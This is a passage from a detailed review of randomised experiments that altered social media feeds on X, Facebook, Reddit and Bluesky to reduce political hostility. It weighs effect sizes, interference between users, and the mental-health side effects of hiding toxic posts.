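The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans and excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political posts, about a quarter of those screened. A total of 1,256 people finished, 727 in the demotion trial and 529 in the trial that increased exposure to hostile posts. Before the changes, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants viewed. Demotion cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, while the other trial raised it by 23%.

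Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the thermometer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two trials, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation. The researchers found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans.

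The two trials had effects of similar size, although the researchers moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each treated user's feed in one and inserted an average of only 11 a day in the other. If every hostile post had the same effect, demotion should have changed feelings far more. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect, because the researchers drew them from the highest-scoring posts that X had recommended to participants with the same politics. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ greatly.

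Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. In these surveys, demoting hostile posts made people 3.24 degrees warmer towards the other party, and adding hostile posts made them 2.56 degrees colder. In the demotion trial, control participants answered just after a hostile post, and treated participants answered where that post would have been. The in-feed result therefore includes people's immediate reaction to a single post.

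In the in-feed surveys, demoting hostile posts lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding more raised them by 5.1 and 4.4. Neither change affected calm or excitement. When the researchers asked after the trial how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media that week, they found no significant differences.

The researchers detected no significant change in time spent, sessions, likes, reposts or replies, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.52% in the control group, a difference that would matter to a platform if it were real.

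About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Participants are therefore unlikely to have given warmer or colder ratings to please the researchers. About a quarter of the 1,662 people who enrolled did not finish, but dropout rates did not differ detectably between the treated and control groups.

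### Five redesigned feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more designs over a longer period. Its browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues chose three of the five designs through a competition with expert judges and picked the other two themselves. Each design had between 1,300 and 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700.

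The table shows the effect of each design on the Challenge's index of affective polarisation. The intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Design | Change to the feed | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
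| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
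| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

Only Add News and the design that demoted toxic posts had significant effects on their own, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the other three did not necessarily fail. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the trial was too small to tell the designs apart. The two bridging designs did not differ significantly, so the trial only weakly suggests that demoting toxic posts matters more than promoting constructive ones.

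Add News was meant to increase people's knowledge of current events, but it had no detectable effect on their knowledge. If it did reduce dislike, it probably did so in some other way. Its estimated effect is close to that of an earlier experiment in which Facebook users subscribed to outlets from the other side, which reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD according to Stray and colleagues.

Diverse Approval's small effect is weak evidence against bridging. Community Notes uses people's ratings to identify notes that appeal across political divides. For Diverse Approval, the team instead used a language model to predict how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and did not systematically check the predictions. The posts may have appealed to both parties less than predicted.

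Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on either empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, the outcomes they considered closest to affective polarisation.

### Who dropped out, and when

Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension. Most of the others removed it within a week, and everyone saw their ordinary feed for at least 14 days after joining, so the new feeds cannot have caused these early departures. The departures make the sample less representative of social media users, but they do not bias the comparison between groups.

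The later loss of participants is a greater concern, because only 53% of the sample answered a survey after the baseline one. The analysis compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones, so the polarisation result depends on the about 5,000 people who answered a later survey.

Response rates in the treated and control groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also found that people's background, social media use and initial polarisation predicted who would respond equally well in both groups. These checks would miss a difference between the groups if the new feeds put off one kind of person, the ordinary feed put off equal numbers of another, and the two kinds differed only in ways the researchers had not measured.

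The polarisation result covers less than the trial's six months. The two bridging designs began in early September. The other three began in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. The first follow-up survey opened on 29 October, when people in those three groups had seen a changed Facebook feed for about a week. The last survey closed on 20 January. The published estimate combines the two surveys, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded.

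### Pooling and multiple tests

Combining the five designs gives a more precise estimate of the average effect of such redesigns on polarisation. Stray and colleagues report that they planned this before the trial. But a platform would have to choose a particular feed, and the average is little help in deciding which one.

All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but they are not independent evidence because the researchers compared every design with the same control group. If people in that group became more hostile by chance, all five designs would seem to work.

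Another reason for caution is that the trial's registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) lists ten primary outcomes. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Stray and colleagues do not mention a correction for this.

The pooled estimate of the fall in polarisation and its standard error imply a *p*-value of about 0.02. The simplest correction for testing ten outcomes would require a value below 0.005, so the fall would not be significant, although the slight worsening in user experience would be. Correcting only for the five designs would require 0.01. Add News is right at that threshold, and the design that demoted toxic posts narrowly misses it.

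That correction is probably too strict for the pooled result. Four of the five designs were meant to reduce polarisation, so polarisation was not just one of ten outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues' results also make a real effect more plausible. Even so, a fall of 0.027 SD that is only just distinguishable from zero needs replication.

The thermometer result is even less certain. The gap between ratings of the two parties fell by 1.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3.0 to a rise of 0.1. Neither the rise in ratings of the other party nor the fall in ratings of people's own party was significant by itself.

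Stray and colleagues compare the Challenge's 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. The two figures measure different things, because Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party. If about half of the 1.5 points came from warmer feelings towards the other party, the comparable figure is less than one point.

### Jigsaw's role

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to fund the two bridging designs. Both rely on Jigsaw's Perspective software, which classifies the tone of comments, and Jigsaw staff co-wrote the paper. One of the two significant results therefore concerns a tool made by a funder. Stray and colleagues declared no competing interests, but readers could reasonably consider Jigsaw's involvement to be one.

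There is little sign that Jigsaw's involvement affected the findings. The researchers registered their plan for the two designs before they began testing them, and the people who analysed the data did not work for Jigsaw. The other Jigsaw design had no significant effect. Add News had the largest estimated effect and did not use Perspective.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that users can adopt as their default, so researchers can control which posts are candidates for the feed and their order. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election.

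- The engagement-based feed favoured popular posts that resembled what the user had liked before.
- The chronological feed showed recent posts, drawn from Bluesky in general rather than from the most popular posts.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that were toxic or came from people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. It raised political posts that a classifier judged constructive.

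The new feed's scoring formula, given in the paper's supplement, includes terms for toxicity and constructiveness. Some of the fall in toxic posts was therefore built into the design, and the trial does not show that limiting dominant accounts would be enough. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the lead researcher's business school, instead describes the feed as only reducing the prominence of accounts that other algorithms amplify, without moderating content.

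Moral outrage and political content increased most in the engagement-based feed compared with the chronological feed. After the election, the engagement-based feed showed people nearly 80% more moral outrage, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*, and 57% more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight. The new feed showed less of both than the engagement-based feed did.

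The new feed also showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement-based feed, even though it was designed to favour such content. Brady and colleagues traced part of the problem to the classifier. About 10% of the posts it labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by adding a line of condemnation to a reasoned argument. The engagement-based feed amplified these posts because it amplified outrage.

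In weekly surveys, participants estimated how much each party disliked the other and how acceptable other Bluesky users found toxic political posts. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated hostility between the parties but underestimated other users' tolerance of toxic posts. Brady suggests in the Kellogg Insight article that toxic posts often start visible arguments, which readers may take as a sign of disapproval.

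According to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, the engagement-based feed made people's estimates of what others found acceptable about 5 points less accurate. After the election, it also raised the perceived hostility of the other party by about 4.5 points and of the participant's own party by about 3.5. The new feed made people more accurate about what others found acceptable but did not significantly change how much hostility they perceived.

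The same summary reports no detectable change in how extreme people's policy positions were. Increases in political sectarianism, a measure of how alien, dislikeable and immoral people find the other party, were small and not significant. The feeds also did not significantly change how often participants reacted to toxic or emotional posts, though the trial could rule out only large effects. Only 13.6% of participants ever reacted to a toxic post, and the most active 5% made three-quarters of those reactions.

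The engagement-based feed therefore had a clearer effect on people's beliefs about others than on their own views or behaviour. False beliefs about the other side's hostility might increase dislike over a longer period, but an eight-week trial is too short to show whether they do.

Participants also had to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week, so they were not using Bluesky entirely as they pleased. Daily activity on the platform rose more than tenfold around the time of the study, and people who had joined since September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users. These changes affected all three groups, so they do not undermine the comparison, but the feeds might have different effects on a more settled platform.

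### Slanted video recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a purpose-built site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. They varied whether the recommended videos were politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy attitudes.

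The sessions were short, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of use. Stray and colleagues also caution that findings from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. The result does not conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' findings, which concern feelings about the other party rather than opinions on policy.

### Why some redesigns reduced dislike when switching algorithms off did not

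The Challenge's results may differ less from those of the Meta trials than they appear to, because the Meta trials could not rule out an effect as small as the Challenge's 0.027 SD.

The effect Piccardi and colleagues found looks larger than that of Facebook's chronological feed, but it is also uncertain. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the effect of demoting posts is about 0.08 SD, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. That interval overlaps with the range of about −0.03 to 0.03 SD that is consistent with the results of the chronological feed trial.

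The Meta trials were far larger than the trials that found effects, so sample size cannot explain the difference in results. Small samples may explain why Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are relatively large. In their demotion trial, an effect below about 2 degrees would not have been significant, and small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect. Their participants also received a stronger treatment than the Challenge's. They agreed to use X only in the browser and spent an average of 44 minutes a day there, whereas the Challenge recorded roughly nine minutes a day across all three platforms.

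The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team think the most likely explanation is that Meta tested different changes. None of Meta's changes selected directly for civility. Piccardi and colleagues provide the best support for this view, because they randomised exposure to hostile posts specifically.

Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but had no detectable effect on polarisation. This might be because such content was already rare, so halving it changed few posts. Political posts of every kind made up about 7% of what the median US Facebook user saw, while hostile political posts alone made up nearly 11% in Piccardi and colleagues' sample, which excluded people who saw little politics. Researchers with access to Meta's exposure logs could test this explanation by checking whether the chronological feed had a larger effect on people who had previously seen the most incivility.

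The effect may also depend on the platform. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the fall in polarisation shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates are statistically compatible and X users differ from non-users.

However, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when they switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Together with Piccardi and colleagues' results, this supports the view that the effect depends on the type of content, not just the platform. But the two trials also differed in length, year and survey questions.

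Researchers could use existing data to test whether differences in the survey questions explain the trials' different results. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the Challenge's index also includes feelings about one's own party. Calculating the same measure for every trial would show whether the results still differ.

No reanalysis can separate the effect of the feeds from that of the election year, because Meta ran its trials in 2020, with emergency measures in place for part of the time, while the browser and Bluesky trials took place in 2024. A direct test would randomly assign people on one platform, in the same months, to a chronological feed, a feed with more content from the other side or a feed with fewer hostile posts, and give them all the same survey. The Challenge came closest, but it had no chronological feed and too few people to distinguish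 the effects of its five designs.

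## What individual trials miss when a whole platform changes

The feed trials described so far changed what a small minority of users saw while everyone else kept the ordinary feed. People who post had no reason to write differently for so few readers, and the platform's ranking system was still trained mostly on data from people outside the trial. If a platform gave everyone a redesigned feed, all of these conditions would change at once, and the effect could be larger or smaller than in the trials, or in the opposite direction.

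### The trial effect and the full-rollout effect

Let *z* be the list of who has the new feed, with a 1 for each treated user and a 0 for everyone else. Let *Y*ᵢ(*z*) be the polarisation of user *i* under that list. If *Y*ᵢ depends only on user *i*'s own entry, there is no interference. If changing somebody else's entry can change *Y*ᵢ, there is. The full-rollout effect is the average, over all users, of

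*Y*ᵢ(everyone treated) − *Y*ᵢ(nobody treated)

The effect of a full rollout is the difference between a platform where everyone has the new feed and one where no one does. A trial instead compares users who have the new feed with users who don't, while, say, 1% of the platform has it. The result is sure to match the full-rollout effect only if there is no interference, meaning that no user's outcome depends on which feed other users have.

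In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) makes the same distinction in the debate over teenagers' mental health. A trial in which one teenager quits social media while her friends carry on can inform her own decision. It is poor evidence about what happened when a whole generation joined, because mass use also changes life for those who abstain. Epidemiologists face this problem when they study vaccines, since one person's risk of infection depends on how many others are vaccinated.

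Suppose a new feed lowers a treated user's polarisation by 0.03 SD. Authors also adapt to the feed, which changes everyone's polarisation, treated or not, by 0.05 SD times the share of users who have it. The table shows the change from a platform where nobody has the new feed, first if authors become milder and then if they become harsher.

| Share treated | Milder authors: treated users | Milder authors: untreated users | Harsher authors: treated users | Harsher authors: untreated users |
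|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0305 | −0.0005 | −0.0295 | +0.0005 |
| 50% | −0.055 | −0.025 | −0.005 | +0.025 |
| 100% | −0.08 | – | +0.02 | – |

The measured difference is −0.03 in both the 1% trial and a trial on half the platform, whichever way authors respond. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the full-rollout effect, which is +0.02 if authors become harsher and −0.08 in the other case. If authors become harsher, even the 1% trial does slight net harm, because the small rise among the untreated 99% outweighs the fall among the treated.

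The simulations of partial coverage in the Italian Twitter study could not reveal such a reversal, because their model had no interference between users.

### Other users

People in a trial's treatment group may share different posts, which changes what their followers see. The clearest evidence that such effects can be large comes from a voting experiment described in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025). Facebook users in the United States could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and a further 280,000 through their friends.

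Spillover also reaches the control group. If some of its members vote more because their friends were treated, the gap between the groups shrinks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore expect individual trials to understate the effects of social media on society. They add that feedback can dampen or reverse an effect, so a trial's result is not a reliable minimum.

According to *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025), a person's outcome can depend on the treatment of people far from them in the network, even if everyone responds only to those nearby. Leaving participants' direct friends out of a trial therefore would not guarantee that the comparison group is unaffected by the treatment.

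Voting is a public act that friends can copy, but there is less evidence that calmer behaviour spreads in the same way. In Kalra's experiment, users shown randomly drawn posts shared fewer toxic posts, so their followers presumably saw fewer too. The Bluesky trial found no clear change in how often people reacted to toxic posts.

### Authors

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn from this what spreads. Over time this changes the posts available to everyone, including people whose own feeds have no effect on their beliefs. Ranking can therefore seriously affect public debate even when trials on readers find no effect. Munger, who writes the blog *Never Met a Science*, goes further and argues that the largest effect of social media, by far, is how audience feedback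 influences the people who produce content.

A small trial cannot detect how authors would change their posts in response to a new feed, because they hardly notice the trial. Suppose an author's insulting posts get 100,000 views each, and the feed cuts views of them by 90% among readers who have it. If 1% of readers have the feed, the author loses 900 views per post, far less than the usual variation from one post to the next. If everyone has it, the author loses 90,000 views per post and has a strong reason to change what they post.

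Clementson's article is a commentary, and its argument does not establish how people who post would respond to a particular remedy. They might drop the insults, but they might also learn what the classifier rewards. The classifier in the Bluesky trial labelled some outraged posts constructive, so a full rollout of that feed would give people a reason to write more of them.

Community Notes comes closest to a full rollout of a bridging rule, because Twitter changed the rule for all contributors at once. The before-and-after studies described earlier suggest but do not prove that contributors adapted their ratings to what the system rewarded.

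### A shared ranking model

Platforms usually train their ranking models on data from all users, including both groups in a trial. Suppose the new feed shows posts by unfamiliar authors and some prove popular. The shared model learns from this and starts recommending those posts to the control group too. The control group then no longer shows what would have happened without the new feed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

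The field evidence comes from a recommender system with millions of users. The company boosted recently published content in 25% of countries. In the other countries, the ranking rule stayed the same, but engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if the system had learned from the treated countries' data which new content to recommend elsewhere.

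Countries with similar tastes might have changed together for some other reason, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not rigorous proof. But a shared trend would probably have appeared in the treated countries too.

Randomising whole countries, or other clusters of similar users, reduces the bias because most of what the system learns from a group stays within that group. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the share of the bias that remains equals the share of learning that crosses between clusters. If 80% of what the system learns about users from other people's behaviour comes from within their own country, randomising by country would remove 80% of the bias. The field data show that some leakage remained, but not how much the design removed, because the company did not also test the change by randomising individual users.

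The researchers also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items under several pairs of algorithms. Clustering generally reduced the bias, but at the main settings it did so less than two other designs. One of these trained each algorithm only on its own group's data, and the other also divided the items between the groups. Both sometimes created a new bias in the opposite direction because each algorithm had less data to learn from. Clustering avoided this, but its estimates were less precise.

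Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win a trial. Recommendation algorithms have to balance showing what already seems popular against trying other items to learn whether people like them. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse trials that compare two algorithms that strike this balance differently. An algorithm that never experiments does badly on its own because it can get stuck on a poor choice. In a trial with shared data, it benefits from the other algorithm's discoveries without making the failed attempts itself, so it can come out ahead. If the worse algorithm's fault is that it experiments too much, sharing data does not change the winner.

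These theorems cover simplified algorithms and measures such as clicks rather than polarisation. They matter for remedies because a platform is unlikely to adopt a feed that seems to lose engagement. If a bridging feed finds civil posts with wide appeal, the ordinary feed may perform better when run alongside it than it would alone.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

The ranking also learns from each treated user's reactions, which can make an intervention backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. The platform worked with 28 celebrities on short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

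From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one video per user. The average user's feed contains roughly 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the treatment group. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received one only because of the boost.

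Late-night use remained between about 3.6% and 6.9% higher over the eight weeks after the campaign ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

The campaign-week result is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis treats each user's days as independent observations, which understates the uncertainty. But even if every user had behaved identically on all eight days, the standard errors would be only about 2.8 times as large, and the late-night increase would still be about 13 standard errors from zero. As expected, people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect. There was also no effect on viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control.

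Luo and colleagues think that the ranking had shown some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders drew reactions, and the system learned from those reactions and then chose videos that suited these users better. The mix of recommended videos supports this explanation, since it changed across many of the platform's 38 content categories and stayed changed after the boost ended. The categories that gained most were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign.

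Users became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. This counts against the rival explanation that the reminders worked as adverts for celebrities, since adverts should have made users more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. The researchers do not rule that explanation out.

The evidence for learning is still indirect, because the study does not track changes inside the ranking model. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share for games rose by 3.9% in both periods. Some of that shift might have come from people watching at later hours, when the feed may differ. The researchers predicted the largest response among users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that prediction, but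 the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment did not measure polarisation, and its percentages do not apply to political feeds. But a remedy that inserts posts also produces new reactions, which the ranking algorithm uses to choose later posts. If a feed adds articles from the other side's newspapers and a user replies to them angrily, the algorithm may show that user more arguments. A prompt or a temporary campaign could have the same effect after it ends, so researchers should keep measuring what people see for weeks afterwards.

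In the browser trials, the platform's ranking model kept learning while the researchers altered the feeds it produced. The results therefore include some of the model's response to treated users' behaviour, but they cannot show how a model would rank posts after learning from millions of people using the new feed.

### Designs that come closer to a full rollout

Felton recommends randomising whole groups when an intervention might change the social environment. On a social network, the right group depends on how the intervention's effects spread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest recruiting connected sections of the network, for instance by asking participants to bring in their contacts. This would capture some of the effects that pass between friends but would do little to change the incentives of people who post.

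To measure how authors adapt, a group must contain both the authors and most of their readers. American states would not work well for national politics. If only a tenth of a politician's readers live in the treated states, the new feed changes what the politician gains from each post by about a tenth as much as it would if all the readers had it. Countries with their own languages are better separated, as are large discussion communities on Reddit. But there are few such countries, and they differ in their parties, elections and news, so a trial comparing them would be much less precise than one that randomly assigned the same number of people individually.

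Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of users treated. They could give the new feed to 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others, choosing both the regions and the users at random. In the earlier example, untreated users in the 90% regions would be 0.04 SD less polarised than those in the 10% regions if authors became milder, and 0.04 SD more polarised if authors became harsher. An ordinary trial could not tell these cases apart. Each region would need to contain most of its authors' readers, and the trial would have to last long enough for authors to adapt.

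Platforms often introduce new features in steps, called a ramp-up. Li and colleagues propose using the ramp-up to check a trial's result: if overall performance falls as more users move to the apparently better algorithm, the result may be wrong. The same logic applies to polarisation, but the signal would be weak. In the harsher case, moving the whole platform from the old feed to the new one raises average polarisation by 0.02 SD, about as much as it has risen in a typical year in the United States. An election could easily hide a change of that size, so different regions would need to have different shares of users on the new feed at the same time.

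A third design, the switchback, gives everyone one feed for a period and then switches everyone to the other. This avoids interference between groups, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. The sleep reminder was still affecting late-night use eight weeks later, and on X the accounts people had followed under the algorithm kept influencing their chronological feeds. Each period might therefore have to last for months, during which the news would change too. Brennan and colleagues add that switchbacks need a lot of traffic, which makes them unattractive to the company.

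If the shared model is the only concern, a platform can train a separate model for each group. Li and colleagues point out that this leaves each model with less data, which matters most when the treatment group is small. Training separate models also requires extra computing and engineering for every experiment, and it would not reduce interference through friends or authors.

Outside researchers can avoid depending on a platform by building their own system. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, describe Twilly, a phone app that shows people altered versions of their X feeds, which browser extensions cannot do on phones. But about half of the recruits had not used X recently enough to qualify, and roughly half of the participants dropped out. The app also could not control what people saw when they used X elsewhere.

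Feeds built for Bluesky give researchers more control but less realistic conditions. A referee who assessed the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* noted that participants would be new, anonymous users without their friends, family or colleagues. They would have less reputation to protect and a less typical social experience. The trial also randomised individuals within a much larger network, so it could not show how people would post if everyone had the new feed. Researchers could in principle test this by assigning whole communities to different feeds on a closed platform, but they would have to attract users who cared about their audience there.

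### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers apply for some of the data they would need. Vetted researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to civic discourse and elections. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on each application. A platform can ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously threaten security or trade secrets.

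The European Commission's rules on researchers' access to platform data took effect on 29 October 2025. Their preamble gives examples of what researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of a platform's own tests of new features. With these, researchers could check how exposure and sharing changed as a new feed reached more people. The Digital Services Act separately covers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers that access.

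Article 40 does not let researchers decide who gets which feed. If a company introduces a feature everywhere on the same day, its records will have the same weaknesses as the Community Notes data. Researchers would still need surveys to measure attitudes.

### Would the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect grow?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team found that the new feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. They expect a larger reduction if a platform adopted the feeds, for three reasons: the feeds would also reach phones, less polarised people would share less polarising material, and those who post would have an incentive to change what they write.

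The first reason is the strongest, and it does not depend on interference. The trial changed only what people saw on a computer, so a platform could change much more of what they see. Piccardi and colleagues found a larger effect among people who spent far longer on the altered feed, which is consistent with this, but the two trials also differed in other ways.

To support the second reason, Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content. But the trial changed attitudes so little that any resulting change in sharing may also be small. Demoting hostile posts could also reduce sharing more directly, because people cannot reshare posts they never see. Even this might add little to the effect of a full rollout. If demotion worked as well for everyone as it did in Piccardi and colleagues' trial, few others would anyway have seen most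 of the hostile posts that people stopped sharing.

The team can test part of this argument with the 1.2 million posts and comments they collected from participants, and they plan to report how toxic these were. If treated users' posts were no less toxic than the control group's, the case for a benefit that spreads between users would be weaker.

The third reason could matter most, but the trial provides no evidence on it. Stray and colleagues cite theoretical and observational work in which authors respond to ranking. This work supports the idea that authors would adapt, but not that they would become milder. Their response may also differ between the five designs. In the bridging feeds, authors could try to improve their posts' rating from the tone classifier by changing a few words. Add News draws its added posts from a fixed list of outlets, so authors who are not on the list cannot get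 their posts added by changing their style.

Stray and colleagues also suggest that six months was long enough to measure equilibrium effects, because users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That argument applies only to how treated users adjust to their own feeds. The people who write posts and the platform's ranking could not reach a new equilibrium while almost everyone still had the old feed.

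Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. If enough people adopt them, researchers may be able to see whether authors change their posts. But because users will choose the feeds themselves, any comparison with other users would need some added randomisation, such as sending invitations to randomly chosen communities. Until a study measures how authors respond, it will be unclear whether their response helps or harms. A harmful response of only 0.027 SD would cancel the benefit found in the trial.

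## Side effects, outcome measures and the size of trial needed

A remedy can reduce dislike between political opponents and still make users worse off in another way. In the trial with the clearest reported harm, people became more anxious and depressed after a browser extension hid toxic posts in their feeds.

### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the extension:

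- The first hid any post or comment that Jigsaw's Perspective software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic.
- The second also hid posts that another classifier scored as treating an opposing group as inferior or less than human.
- The third hid posts at random, at a roughly similar rate.
- The fourth hid nothing.

The main analysis compared the first two groups with the last two. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treated groups saw.

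After six weeks, 664 people completed questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. Symptoms were 0.15 SD worse in the treated groups (95% interval 0.05 to 0.25), which is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and about 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points. Results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025.

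Hiding random posts did not appear to upset people. Symptoms in that group were 0.08 SD milder than in the group with untouched feeds (interval −0.24 to 0.08). Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with hiding random posts. Together, these figures imply that symptoms were about 0.12 SD worse with toxic posts hidden than with an untouched feed, which is the comparison that matters most to a platform.

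The researchers think that toxic posts carry social information. An angry post by a friend shows what the user's circle is arguing about, and someone who never sees it may feel left out. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on any secondary outcome. The effect on symptoms was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts. It was 0.17 SD for heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD for heavy X users, but 0.01 SD for heavy Reddit users, who mostly read about topics rather than people they know.

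The loneliness result is less secure than the symptom result. The researchers added the loneliness questions in October 2024, after the first round had shown an unexpected worsening, so the estimate of 0.34 SD comes from only 171 people in the second round. A programming mistake also dropped one of the three questions in the standard scale. First-round participants answered the questions only at twelve weeks, and the difference among them was 0.07 SD and not significant.

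The main result held up in several checks. Treated and control participants were equally likely to finish, and the preregistered analysis gave a similar figure. But the researchers enrolled 1,394 people instead of the planned 2,600 or so, and at this precision only an estimate of about 0.10 SD or more would have been significant. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.15 SD. The size is also surprising, because it implies that hiding about 8% of posts and comments harms people more than leaving Facebook altogether helps them. In the earlier trials that the researchers cite, leaving improved people's emotional state by 0.06 to 0.09 SD.

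Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that they studied only desktop users, over a few weeks, and only the people whose feeds they cleaned. The trial does not count benefits to the targets of abuse. The researchers are also keeping participants' answers to questions about politics for a separate paper. Until that paper appears, nobody can compare the harm with any fall in polarisation among the same people.

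### Why the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no such harm

The Challenge's redesigned feeds had no detectable effect on well-being (−0.003 SD, interval −0.040 to 0.034). The design most similar to the hiding trial used Perspective to move toxic posts down, and its effect was +0.003 SD (−0.050 to 0.056).

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If both trials measured the same thing and the true effects were equal, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. But chance could explain much of it, because a true harm of about 0.05 SD would lie at the edge of both intervals.

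Reordering posts may also be less harmful than hiding them. The Challenge's extension moved posts only within a batch of a few dozen, so people who kept scrolling could still see their friends' arguments. If the hiding trial did harm by making people lonely, reordering should do less harm.

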